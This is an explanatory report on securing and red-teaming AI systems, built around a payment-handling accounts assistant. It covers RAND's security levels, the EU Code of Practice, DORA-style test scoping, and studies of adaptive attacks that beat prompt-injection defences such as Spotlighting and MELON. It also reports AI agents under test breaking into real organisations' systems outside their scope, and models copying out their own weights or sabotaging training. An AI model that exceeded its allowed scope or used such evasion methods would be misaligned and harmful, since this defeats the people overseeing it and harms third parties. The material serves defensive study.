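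Some of the measures RAND lists also rely on secrecy. In one, the operator adds a private prefix ahead of each user's prompt. The prefix resembles a key because the operator can change it in a minute, but there is no proof that an attacker needs to know it to succeed. For the best-protected models, RAND also recommends treating details of the security system as sensitive.

The sensible compromise is to give the filter's design to the testers and keep it from everyone else. If testers who have read the code can't bypass the filter, secrecy adds further protection. If they can, and only testers who haven't read it fail, the company is relying on secrecy and should find out how many people already know the design.

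### RAND's five attackers and five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and sorted attackers into five categories by their resources. For each category, it described a security level (SL) that should stop those attackers. Each level also includes the requirements of the levels below it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the categories unchanged.

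| Attackers | Resources for one operation | Examples of what the matching level requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | SL1: multi-factor login, software updates, access logs |
| 2. Professional opportunists | One capable professional, several weeks, $10,000 | SL2: weights only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| 3. Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider with less money and more access | SL3: interfaces that make copying the weights hard, an insider-threat programme, an elite outside red team, two independent layers of security |
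| 4. Standard operations by leading state services | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, state resources | SL4: hardware limits on how fast data can leave, protection of the weights even during computation, four independent layers |
| 5. Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists years ahead of public knowledge, years of work, $1 billion | SL5: storage on a completely isolated network, protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence, eight independent layers |

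To decide which measures belong at which level, RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover. Experts rated how feasible each one was for each category of attacker. RAND then assigned each defence to the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly use the method it defends against.

The levels are therefore based on informed opinion. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable.

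These levels concern the theft of weights, not resistance to jailbreaks. RAND excludes the misuse of legitimate interfaces and any prompt injection that doesn't make the model run code. It recommends a few measures that also bear on jailbreaks, such as training on adversarial examples, but a developer could reach SL5 and still sell access to a model that any patient customer can jailbreak. If a vendor said its model was protected at SL3, the accounts department would learn almost nothing about how the model handles false invoices.

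AI companies' own policies make the same separation. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve of these policies and listed the security of weights and the safeguards on deployed models as separate components. Anthropic's policy at the time set a different standard for each, according to *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* (2025). Weights at one of its safety levels had to be "highly protected against non-state attackers", whereas the safeguards had to be robust to "persistent attempts" at misuse, a phrase that does not specify the attacker.

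Two later projects build directly on the levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extend them to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind a model. These are harder to protect than weights because a researcher can reveal one in conversation. The report also describes six additional ways to steal them, including reading a screen over someone's shoulder.

The other project is a draft standard for the top level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026). Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues adopt RAND's fifth category of attacker and write their requirements as an overlay on NIST's SP 800-53. They want AI companies to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029, so the first version concentrates on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

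Under the draft, the weights sit in enclaves inside a network with no outside connection. A physical limit on outgoing bandwidth applies even if every other defence fails. A leading model's weights can take up terabytes, and sending one terabyte over a one-megabit-per-second line would take about three months, which gives defenders time to notice.

Thiergart and colleagues also consider sabotage as well as theft, and they would screen incoming data for poisoning and jailbreak attempts. But they aim to protect a laboratory's internal network, not a product that customers use, and they concede that the best available screening is not enough against sophisticated attackers. They are also unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

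### The security goal in the EU's Code of Practice

European policy has adopted the idea of naming the attacker. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes a Safety and Security chapter from working groups chaired by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake. The chapter applies to providers of models that could cause large-scale harm, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon. The company with the accounts assistant would not have to follow it, but the developer of the underlying model might.

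Providers who sign the Code must define a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers their security measures are meant to stop. The goal must include "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors", and providers must consider their models' current and expected capabilities when setting it.

The Code's list of attackers does not include states. A provider could hardly deny that a state service is an "expected" attacker of a leading model, but the Code leaves it to the provider to say so. The attackers the Code names correspond roughly to RAND's third category. The EU's AI Office can still question a weak security goal, because providers must send it a report explaining how their measures meet the goal and how far they follow guidance such as RAND's.

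Under the Code, insiders include the model itself. Providers must guard against a model that copies out its own weights or sabotages its training, for example by running it in an isolated environment.

The security commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This makes sense if the concern is dangerous capabilities, since a thief could download the more capable model instead. It would make less sense for the accounts assistant, whose weights might reveal something about the old correspondence used to train it.

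Jailbreaks come under a different commitment, which requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" but does not require providers to name an attacker. The closest requirement is in an appendix on model evaluations, which requires evaluators to be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the people who might misuse it in the scenario under study. A provider will therefore have an attacker model for jailbreaks too if it writes careful scenarios, but may not if they are vague.

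### Security as a cost to the attacker

Customers often want a system that will withstand a "determined attacker", but that phrase is hardly more precise than "secure". One way to define it is to say that a determined attacker keeps trying for as long as he expects success to be worth more than the money and effort it takes. A system is then secure against him if success takes more money and effort than it is worth.

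Suppose each attempt costs the attacker *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. On average he needs 1/*p* attempts, so a success costs him *c*/*p*. If success is worth *V* to him, the system is secure when *c*/*p* > *V*.

Suppose a false invoice costs the gang €2 to prepare and the assistant pays one in 400. Each success then costs the gang €800 and brings in €1,900, so it will carry on. To make the fraud unprofitable, a better filter would have to let through fewer than one in 950. The company could also make it unprofitable without making the model any harder to fool, by raising the cost of each attempt (*c*) or lowering the value of a success (*V*). If each invoice had to come from a newly registered supplier, and registering cost the gang €10, a success would cost €4,800. If the company instead cut the assistant's payment limit to €500, the gang would lose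 €300 on every success.

On this view a safeguard can be useful without stopping anyone. In RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, half of the participants who had AI help with hacking tasks ran into refusals, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up requests. The refusals slowed them down, which raised *c*.

Some attackers will try however much time or money an attack takes. The bored clerk enjoys trying, and a state may want a rival's best model so badly that no realistic expense would deter it. For such attackers, the question has to be whether they have the resources to carry out the attack, which is why RAND's categories list resources and leave out motives. Even states have limits, and according to RAND, the most advanced of them carry out their largest operations infrequently.

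Considering only attackers' resources also has a drawback, because most people who could attack a system never will. In RAND's *The Digital Underworld*, Martin Libicki said of bringing down a network that "very few want to". Motives also help a company choose which attacker to plan for first, and banks already use intelligence about real attackers when they plan red-team exercises. Google reports that its consulting arm Mandiant responded to almost four times as many intrusions by financially motivated attackers as by state-backed ones in 2024. State intrusions are better hidden, so the real ratio may be lower, but an accounts department should still plan for fraud gangs first.

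The formula also has to account for attackers reusing an attack that works. With the €500 limit, the gang spends €800 to find a false invoice that works, so it would lose money by attacking a single company. But if ten companies use the same assistant and the same invoice fools all of them, the gang pays €800 for the first success and €2 for each of the other nine, a total of €818, and collects €5,000. This can happen even if each company correctly calculated that it wasn't worth attacking on its own.

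Conventional hackers can profit from flaws identified years earlier. According to RAND, the SamSam ransomware attacked systems between 2015 and 2018 through flaws identified in 2010–2012, and reportedly earned its creators $5.9 million. RAND also warns against estimating security from the price of an attack. A flaw in a web browser might cost $500,000 to find or buy, but a state that already has one pays far less to use it again. The main deterrent is the risk that each use will expose the flaw.

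A jailbreak is even easier to copy, since it may be a paragraph of text that anyone can post online. The hours testers report needing to find one measure only the effort behind the first success, and the effort needed to repeat it depends on how quickly the developer blocks the jailbreak.

AI systems are now reducing the skill and time needed to carry out an attack. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) revisits a set of hacking challenges that RAND had earlier given to people. Even technically skilled participants, with eight hours and chatbots from August 2025, had almost never solved the harder ones. The researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a tool that lets Anthropic's models write and run programs on their own. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with prompts that showed no real knowledge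 of security. A person stepped in only when a process got stuck.

The challenges had no defenders who could notice the attack and respond, so the result applies more to neglected systems than to guarded ones. Sperisen and colleagues add that AI may be helping defenders too, which such challenges cannot measure. Still, expert labour used to be a large part of the cost of an attack. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) lists the difficulty of assembling enough experts as one reason cyberattacks have rarely had broad, lasting strategic effects.

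This means the calculation for the accounts assistant can go out of date even if the system doesn't change. If an AI agent can prepare false invoices for five cents each, a success costs the gang €20, and the €500 limit no longer protects the company. RAND's categories have the same problem because they describe what an operation can do by comparing it with a number of skilled people working for a certain time. An amateur with $1,000 and a good agent may now belong in a higher category than in 2024. A claim that a system is secure against amateurs therefore needs a date and a description of the AI tools the amateurs have.

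## How a red-team exercise is scoped and run

Once a company knows which attackers it wants to withstand, it has to set the scope of the exercise, which covers what the testers may attack, with what access, by what means and for how long. These important decisions are made before testing begins, and they can change the findings. Two good teams can reach opposite findings about the same system because only one had permission to telephone the staff.

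### The eight phases of the OWASP manual

OWASP (2025) published a guide to red-teaming generative AI that covered weaknesses in models as well as flaws in how companies connect them to other software. On 20 October 2026 it added the *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), which divides an exercise into eight phases. The security company NeuralTrust (2026), which contributed to the manual, described the content of each phase when a draft went out for comment in July. Applied to the accounts assistant, the phases look like this:

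| Phase | What the testers do | With the accounts assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Agree the objectives, the team and the rules | The goal is one euro in an account the testers control |
| Reconnaissance | Learn how the target behaves and what defends it | They send ordinary invoices and questions; the wording of a refusal can give away the family of models |
| Attack surface mapping | List every point where someone can reach or influence the system, and match known attacks to each | Email, attachments, the store of past mail, the tools, the clerks' telephones |
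| Exploitation | Attack | False suppliers, invoices with hidden instructions |
| Persistence | Try to make a success outlast the session and to widen what it allows | An email that sits in the store until the assistant retrieves it weeks later |
| Impact assessment | Work out what a real attacker would have gained | How many false invoices the assistant pays before a clerk notices |
| Reporting | Score the results so that others can reproduce them | Successes and failures for each kind of email, with software versions |
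| Remediation | Pair each successful attack with a way to detect it, and keep it for later tests | An alert when ten invoices just under the limit arrive together |

A jailbreak in a simple chat window usually ends with the chat, but an assistant with a searchable store can keep an attacker's text and read it again. An email that does nothing on the day it arrives might take effect a month later, when the assistant retrieves it while checking a different supplier's invoice. Testers who judge each email only by the assistant's immediate reply would miss the delayed effect.

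NeuralTrust lists several measures to report besides the attack success rate. A filter's recall is the share of attacks it catches, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages it blocks. A report needs both, because a filter could catch every attack by blocking all mail. Another measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If one email in 400 works and the attempts are independent, pass@1 is 0.25% and pass@400 is about 63%. The second figure is more relevant when a gang can keep sending invoices.

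In the last phase, successful attacks become regression tests. Developers run these static tests automatically whenever they change the software, to check whether an old vulnerability has returned.

### A one-page scope for the accounts assistant

Suppose the company has hardened the assistant along the lines of EN 304 223 and wants to know whether a fraud gang could still take its money. The scope of the red-team exercise might read as follows.

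| Item | Terms |
|---|---|
| Attacker | A fraud gang that can invent suppliers, send email and telephone the clerks, with €20,000 and several months |
| Goals | One euro in an account the testers control; another supplier's bank details; a planted instruction that the assistant follows a week later |
| In scope | The model, system prompt, filters, mail store, tools, approval screen and clerks |
| Out of scope, with reasons | The model developer's servers and the bank (the company cannot give permission); clerks' private phones and accounts (privacy); theft of the model's weights (a different attacker) |
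| Access | Weeks 1–2: email and telephone only. From week 3: the system prompt, the filters' rules and a registered supplier with a history of real deliveries |
| Safeguards | All on, plus a separate run on the copy with the mail filter off |
| System | Weeks 1–4: a copy, with two testers playing the clerks. Weeks 5–6: the live system |
| Who knows | The finance director, the head of IT and the company's lawyer |
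| Stopping rules | Stop if a genuine payment fails, if real personal data leaves the company or if anything touches a system outside the scope. The finance director and the lead tester can each stop the test at any hour |
| Evidence | Every message, reply and tool action, with times and software versions; a count of all attempts, including failures |
| Report | Within four weeks: goals reached and missed, routes tried, help received |
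| Repair and re-test | A named person and a date for each finding; the testers then repeat the attacks that worked and get three days to find variants |
| Clean-up | The testers return the money, delete planted emails, false suppliers and copied data, and tell the company which passwords to change |

The goals are events that anyone can verify. With a goal like "assess robustness", the testers and the company could disagree at the closing meeting about whether an odd reply counted as a failure.

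The testers have six weeks, while a gang has months. To make up part of the difference, the company starts giving the testers information in the third week that a patient gang might find out for itself. The report has to show when the testers got this help, because an attack that needed knowledge of the filters' rules is less alarming than one that needed only an email address.

The testers also attack the system without the mail filter, to see what the assistant does with an email that gets past it. If they attacked only the complete system and the filter stopped everything, the company would learn nothing about the defences behind it.

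Testing on a copy of the system lets the testers send 20,000 invoices over a weekend without delaying real payments. But the copy may have different permissions from the live system, and testers playing clerks know what to look for. The company therefore needs some testing on the live system too, where the testers send few emails and watch the effect of each.

### How scope decides the result

Suppose the assistant's model is hard to fool, but the company has three other weaknesses. The payment tool checks each invoice against the €2,000 limit but not their total. The assistant accepts anything in the store of past mail. A clerk who should confirm a new bank account by calling the number on file sometimes calls the number printed in the email.

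What a red team finds depends on the access it is given. A team that can reach only the model, through a chat window, tries 5,000 prompts and reports no successful attack. If it can also use the payment tool, it finds that ten false invoices of €1,900 go through in one afternoon. If it can also put emails into the store, it finds that the assistant will quote a false payment history to a clerk as fact. It finds the telephone weakness, which an attacker can exploit without AI, only if it is allowed to call the clerks.

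Even if a report that "a red team found no way to divert payments" is accurate, a customer can't tell which exercise the company ran without also seeing the scope.

Companies choose narrow scopes because testing staff is awkward, testing a live payment system is frightening, or a vendor may have only the model to offer for testing. A manager may also know where the weak point is and prefer that nobody look there. European financial regulators have written rules that make it harder to keep a known weak point out of scope.

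### How banks test themselves against real attackers

The European Central Bank (ECB) established TIBER-EU, a framework for "threat intelligence-based ethical red-teaming". The ECB's *What is TIBER-EU?* describes tests that mimic real attackers and cover people and processes as well as technology. The Bank of England's older scheme, CBEST, follows the same general idea. The European Union made such testing a legal duty through the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the procedure, which mirrors TIBER-EU. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Guide* (2025) explains how to apply the framework to DORA tests of significant banks.

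DORA's tests apply to firms whose failure would hurt others, such as systemically important banks and payment institutions that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years. These firms must run a test at least every three years, although the authority can change the interval.

The bank proposes the scope, but it must list every critical or important function and justify any it leaves out, so a manager who wanted to keep a weak point out of the test would have to invent a reason and sign it. The bank's management body and the financial authority must both approve the document.

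An outside firm, the threat intelligence provider, then studies who might attack the bank and how. This usually takes about four weeks, according to the European Commission. The provider proposes scenarios. The head of the control team, the small group of bank insiders who manage the test, selects at least three after consulting the testers and the authority. The authority approves the report that contains them. Together, the scenarios must cover attacks on the availability of a service, the integrity of data and confidentiality. At most one may be based on a threat that nobody has seen yet.

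The tests take place on live systems because the aim is to find out whether a real attack on the whole bank would succeed. The bank's defenders, the blue team, don't know about the test, since staff who expected one would be more alert than usual. To keep the test secret, the control team refers to it by a code name.

The active attack lasts at least 12 weeks. If testers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", which is information or access that lets them go on to the next stage. This keeps them from spending all 12 weeks on the outer defences and learning nothing about the systems behind them.

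An external red team needs a manager with at least five years' experience of penetration testing and red-teaming, and two other testers with at least two years each. It must supply five references and carry insurance against its own misconduct and negligence. A bank may use its own staff if the authority agrees, but it must use external testers for every third test. Banks that the EU classes as significant must always use external testers. In exceptional circumstances, a bank can hire external testers who don't meet the experience requirements if it takes measures against the extra risk and records those measures.

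When the attack ends, the testers have four weeks to write their report. Within ten weeks, they and the blue team replay the attack, comparing what the testers did with what the blue team saw. The bank then produces a repair plan that gives the cause of each weakness, the risk of not fixing it and the people responsible for the repair. The Commission's procedure doesn't require the testers to attack again to see whether the repairs work.

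At the end of the test, the authority issues an attestation. Under the template in the ECB's *TIBER-EU Attestation Guidance* (2025), this document confirms that the bank took part in a test that followed the rules. It lists the dates, the length of the attack, the functions in scope and the documents the authority examined, but does not record whether the testers got in. The ECB (2025) states in its framework that a test does not result in a "pass or fail", so a bank can receive the same attestation whether the testers reached every target or none.

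It is probably right that a bank cannot fail the exercise, because a bank that could fail would have a strong incentive to pick an easy scope and obstruct the testers. But the attestation does not prove to customers that the bank is secure.

### Which of these rules suit AI systems

The list of exclusions with reasons would work for any AI product and takes almost no effort to write. A vendor that did not test the payment tool, for example, would have to say so and explain why.

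Having an outsider propose the scenarios would also help. AI specialists tend to test the attacks they know, whereas someone who studies fraud would start from how gangs steal from accounts departments. The OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* includes a similar step, in which testers identify the threats and likely attackers before they design any attacks.

Leg-ups, in which the company helps testers past an obstacle, carry over easily. If the mail filter blocks all the testers' emails for two weeks, the company can switch it off on the copy or place an email directly in the store. Replays need some adjustment. A language model may respond differently to the same message, so the testers would have to repeat an attack many times and report how often it worked.

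DORA also covers suppliers, which matters because few companies that deploy an assistant own the model inside it. Contracts for services that support a bank's critical functions must require the supplier to cooperate in the bank's tests. Where one bank's test could harm a supplier's other customers, several banks can share a "pooled" test in which the supplier hires the outside tester. Pooling seems even better suited to AI models, since thousands of companies may use the same one and most of them are too small to demand their own test. Each company would still have to test its own prompts, tools and staff.

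The three-year interval is much too long for AI systems, because a supplier may replace the model several times in that period and the company can rewrite the system prompt in an afternoon. A change in the model, the tools or the permissions is a better trigger for a new exercise than a date, with automated regression tests between exercises.

A twelve-week test is probably too long for a mid-sized company that pays invoices. The Commission restricts these tests to institutions where the complexity and risk of testing are justified.

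The experience requirement also needs rewriting. Read literally, it could allow a team with no experience of language models and would exclude a skilled jailbreaker who had never broken into a network. The obvious solution is a mixed team. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) describes how Microsoft, which has its own AI red team, brings in universities, independent researchers and regional experts through an External Red Team Alliance.

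### Whether AI red teams look too narrowly at the model

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that AI red-teaming usually tests the model and neglects everything around it. They say that red-teaming began as a way of questioning plans, and that a company that waits until it has a finished product misses much of the benefit. They want "macro-level" red-teaming of the whole system at seven stages, from the first idea to retirement, in addition to "micro-level" red-teaming of the model.

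At the first stage, a red team would ask whether the accounts department needs a language model at all. Ordinary matching software might be able to pay most of the invoices, and nobody can manipulate it with a prompt. During design, the team would examine how the tools and the approval screen interact. Once the assistant was in use, it would check whether the clerks got so many false alarms that they had stopped reading the alerts. At retirement, it would look for bank details left in old backups.

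Teams should also share findings between the levels. If a prompt injection gets past the model, someone should look again at the assistant's permissions, and if the company adds a new tool, the model's testers need new attacks.

Narrow tests are useful because other people can repeat them and compare the results. If 5,000 fixed prompts produce 12 successful attacks against one model and 90 against another, a buyer can see that the first model resisted those prompts better, and a sceptic can run them again. A six-week exercise with telephone calls is hard to repeat because the clerks now know the trick. If a different team finds nothing next year, the company can't easily tell whether the system improved or the second team was worse. A team told to question everything may also spend its time in meetings instead of testing.

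*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* recommends pairing red-teaming with systematic testing, and it concedes that methods from computer security may not transfer fully to systems whose behaviour is probabilistic. It objects to treating one narrow part of red-teaming as the whole exercise.

In the guide from Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI), testers first try individual prompts, then use them to develop attack procedures, and finally attack the entire system. This order is sensible because the cheap early tests show testers which weaknesses to pursue in the expensive attack on the entire system.

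A company choosing between two models should rely mainly on the narrow test. But if the accounts department can afford only one exercise before letting the assistant spend money, it should choose the broad one, because a fraud gang has no reason to limit itself to prompts. This holds even though the broad exercise's result cannot be compared with others.

### The test as a hazard

Testers use working attacks, so they can do damage. The Commission's list of risks for banks includes crashed systems and lost or exposed data. Its rules forbid testers to interrupt critical functions deliberately or to include out-of-scope systems without permission. The testers report at least once a week, and the head of the control team can suspend the test. Afterwards, the testers remove any malware and delete the passwords they collected.

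These rules assume human testers who can read a contract. In 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed or confirmed that models under test had entered the systems of real organisations. During an evaluation, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. None of the organisations whose systems the models entered was supposed to be a target.

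The incidents show that a written scope may not be enough to restrain an AI agent. A human tester has reason to obey a rule such as "do not touch other companies' systems" because he could lose his job or be prosecuted. An agent gets the rule only as an instruction in its prompt and may not follow it, so the test environment has to enforce the limit. The network should refuse any connection that isn't on an approved list, and the agent should have no passwords that work outside the environment. Before the agent starts, someone who didn't build the environment should try to break out of it.

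Weekly reports are too slow for an agent that can make thousands of attempts in an hour. A test with agents needs live monitoring and an automatic stop if the agent tries to reach an unlisted address. It also needs a prepared list of people to call, because an organisation that has just been broken into will want to know at once that the break-in came from a test and what the agent took.

The accounts assistant could cause the same trouble on a smaller scale. If the testers use an automated attacker that writes its own emails, it might find a real paper supplier's address in the mail store and send that supplier a false change of bank details. The assistant could also send one itself while acting on a test email. The copy should therefore have no connection to the outside world, and its mail store should contain invented suppliers.

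Tests can also harm people. The Commission requires the test plan to set ethical limits on deceiving staff, and the report shouldn't name a clerk who falls for a fake phone call. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* points out that testers can suffer from long exposure to harmful material. The report is dangerous too, since it lists attacks that work. Under DORA, the bank's contracts with its external testers must cover how the testers store and destroy the results.

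### Legal protection for outside testers

Many countries make it a crime to enter a computer system without permission. For a hired red team, the signed scope is that permission, so vague wording puts the testers at risk as well as the company. A tester who takes "the mail system" to include the mail provider's servers, and enters them, may have broken the law, because the company can only give permission for systems it controls. Testers need the owner's written consent for any other system. The model developer's terms of use may forbid jailbreaking even when the company that rents the model has asked for it.

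Researchers who weren't hired to test a system have less protection. Suppose a researcher suspects that the accounts assistant follows hidden instructions, sends it a false invoice for one euro and gets paid. She returns the euro and reports the flaw the same day. The company could thank her or call the police. A researcher who can't predict which may not report the flaw, and the gang will still find it.

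A safe harbour is an advance promise not to take action against people who look for flaws in good faith and follow stated rules. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* proposes extending this protection to AI red-teamers and introducing standard forms for reporting flaws and rules of engagement for evaluators. It also proposes that coordination centres pass each report to everyone whose systems may share the flaw. A safe harbour would fit naturally into the vulnerability disclosure policy that EN 304 223 requires.

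The main objection is that a fraudster who gets caught could claim to be a researcher. The rules could deal with most such cases by requiring researchers to register before testing, use only their own accounts, stop at the first proof of a flaw and report it within a day. A gang that has taken €19,000 meets none of these conditions. The conditions must not be so strict that only people who already have a contract can comply.

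A company's promise also doesn't bind prosecutors or the model developer, who might close the researcher's account for attempting a jailbreak. She would need the developer to make the same promise and to leave her account open. Protection against prosecution would have to come from the law or from prosecutors.

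## How defences that passed one test fared against stronger attackers

Suppose the company with the accounts assistant collects 200 malicious emails that fraudsters have used elsewhere and sends them to a copy of the assistant. The mail filter blocks 199, and the assistant ignores the instruction in the last one. The filter's vendor could then claim that no attack succeeded. But a fraudster who saw those emails fail would write a new one to get past the filter.

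Several groups of researchers took defences that had done well on one test and attacked them again with better methods or more effort. Most of the defences failed badly. Some safeguards that large developers run on their own models also failed, but have since become much harder to break.

### From fixed attacks to attackers who learn

Sending the 200 saved emails is a static test, so it covers only attacks that the defence's developers could have seen in advance.

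A generic automated attack generates new attacks without taking account of the defence. A well-known example is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a program that attaches a string of characters to a request and keeps changing the string until the model is likely to comply. The string usually looks like gibberish, which makes it easy to catch. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that measures a text's perplexity, meaning how improbable it is, and rejects anything too improbable. An attacker who knows about this filter can make the attack adaptive by searching for strings that read like ordinary language.

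Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, describe adaptive attacks as a loop of four steps. For the accounts assistant, the loop would run like this:

1. Propose: the attacker writes several emails that might get a false invoice paid.
2. Score: he sends them to a copy of the assistant and grades how far each one got. An email that the filter blocks gets 1, one that makes the assistant ask a clerk about the payment might get 6, and one that gets the invoice paid gets 10.
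3. Select: he keeps the emails with the best scores.
4. Update: he uses what he learned to write the next batch, and starts again.

Without the grades, the attacker couldn't tell a hopeless email from one that nearly worked, so he would guess at random until his first success.

Nasr and colleagues ran this loop in four ways. Their gradient attack uses the model's internal calculations to find the changes in wording that help most, so the attacker needs access to those calculations. Their reinforcement-learning attack trains a language model to attack more effectively by rewarding attempts that score well. The attacking model gets 32 sessions per target, with five tries in each. In their search attack, one language model rewrites the most promising attempts, eight at a time, and another grades the results from 1 to 10. The search stops after 800 queries to the target. Human attackers follow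 the same loop, but they write the attempts and decide what to try next themselves.

### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

Nasr and colleagues, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Their adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. They published the experiment in October 2025 and at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

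| Defence | How it works | Success of an automated adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text so that the model can tell trusted from untrusted parts | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 95% |
| RPO | Adds protective wording, tuned against known jailbreaks, to the prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on examples of jailbreaks | 100% |
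| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of prompt injection | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | The same, for models that use tools | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Three separate filters that look for attacks in incoming text | 90–94% |
| PIGuard | Another such filter | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Asks a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the incoming text; if it fails, the text probably contains instructions | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task, about the same as with no defence |
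| MELON | Runs the assistant again with a harmless request in place of the user's; if it takes the same actions, the text probably caused them | 95% |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because Nasr and colleagues used different tasks, models and attacks for different defences. They warn against using their results this way. They wanted to find out whether each defence deserved its good reputation.

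The contrast is sharpest for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, which are popular because they change only the prompt and need no training. Nasr and colleagues measured attack success rates as low as 1% on the static attacks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks with injected instructions. The search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences.

These headline figures hide a large difference between models, which is easiest to see for Spotlighting:

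| Model | Static attack, no defence | Static attack, Spotlighting | Search attack, no defence | Search attack, Spotlighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 28% | 100% | 99% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 28% | 100% | 99% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% | 1% | 96% | 99% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 0% | 75% | 47% |

The 1% comes from MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama that its developers had trained to resist prompt injection. Its attack success rate was only 5% without Spotlighting, so the training accounts for most of the low figure. On Gemini, Spotlighting barely reduced the success rate of even the static attack, a single template that AgentDojo's creators had published. GPT-5 Mini resisted the search attack much better than the other models. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger search budget would break it too, but they did not show this.

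The number of queries needed for a first success roughly indicates how much effort each defence demands of an attacker. Against Gemini with no defence, the median among successful attacks was 13 queries. With Spotlighting it was 14. PIGuard raised it to 46, but it also blocked so much legitimate work that the share of ordinary tasks Gemini completed fell from 74% to 39%. A company might accept that loss to prevent payroll theft, but its clerks would probably soon ask for the filter to be switched off.

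MELON depends partly on the attacker not knowing which harmless request it uses on its second run, the checking run. The search attack beat it 76% of the time on Llama without any information about the defence. When Nasr and colleagues gave the attacking model full details, it found instructions that take effect on the real run but not on the checking run, and the rate rose to 95%. Keeping MELON's design secret would therefore have given a company some protection, but not much.

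### The human contest

Over 500 people also competed for $20,000 in prizes by attacking AI agents in 40 challenges, some with a defence and some without. They attacked by writing text that an agent would come across while working. The organisers didn't tell them the names of the models or whether a defence was in place, but they could watch the agent's reasoning and actions live. Shorter attacks earned more points, which encouraged participants to keep refining an attack after it had worked.

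They beat every challenge. Against Spotlighting alone they produced 265 successful attacks, and against MELON 69.

Humans also did better than the search attack on the 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both attempted. At least one person succeeded on each, while the search succeeded on 69%. This comparison favours the humans, because hundreds of people could each try a different idea while the search had one run. Only three people attempted all 29. The best succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. So a company that can hire only one tester might do about as well with a good program, but a company facing many attackers should expect somebody to find an attack that both the tester and the program missed.

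The success rates of individual submissions are much lower, and harder to interpret. In the MELON challenge on one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of submissions worked without the defence and 0.4% with it. That is a real improvement, because attackers needed far more attempts per success, although people still got through. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate was higher with Spotlighting (43.7%) than without it (28.8%). The difference more likely arose because different people attempted the two versions, or because the same people had improved by the time they reached the second, than because Spotlighting helped the attackers.

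### What critics could say about these results

Some of these attacks may need more resources than real attackers have. The reinforcement-learning attack requires training a model, and the search against GPT-5 Mini often failed even after 800 queries. But half of the successful searches against Spotlighting on Gemini needed 14 queries or fewer, few enough for a fraud gang to send as emails in a morning.

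A better objection is that real attackers may get less feedback than the search attack did. The search attack used the agent's responses and, when attacking filters, each filter's confidence that the text was malicious. A gang that can only email the accounts department sees neither, and would have to infer them from whether its invoices were paid. It could still get this feedback by buying the filter or downloading the model, so the objection is strongest for a company that built its own defences and never shared them.

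Automated attackers also sometimes get high scores in ways that reveal little about the defence. The reinforcement-learning attacker used against StruQ got a high score by repeating a word many times, because language models tend to continue a repetition. Nasr and colleagues say they checked the attacks by hand to make sure that none counted as a success for such a reason. Without that check, a tester may conclude that a system is weaker than it is.

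The choice of tasks and defences also limits how far the results apply. Nasr and colleagues skipped AgentDojo's banking tasks because they considered them less realistic, so the experiment didn't directly test an assistant that makes payments. They also left out systems such as CaMeL that plan all their actions before reading any untrusted text. Injected text can't change a plan that already exists, so most of the attacks would have failed. These systems are useful only for tasks that can be planned in advance, but because they were left out, the 12 failures don't show that every defence against prompt injection fails.

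### Agents under attack in other experiments

Zhan and colleagues had reached a similar result several months earlier with eight defences for agents. In each of their 100 test cases, an agent read text written by an outsider, such as a product review, that contained an instruction to do harm or steal data. The agents ran on two small open models, and the attacker had full access to both the agent and its defences.

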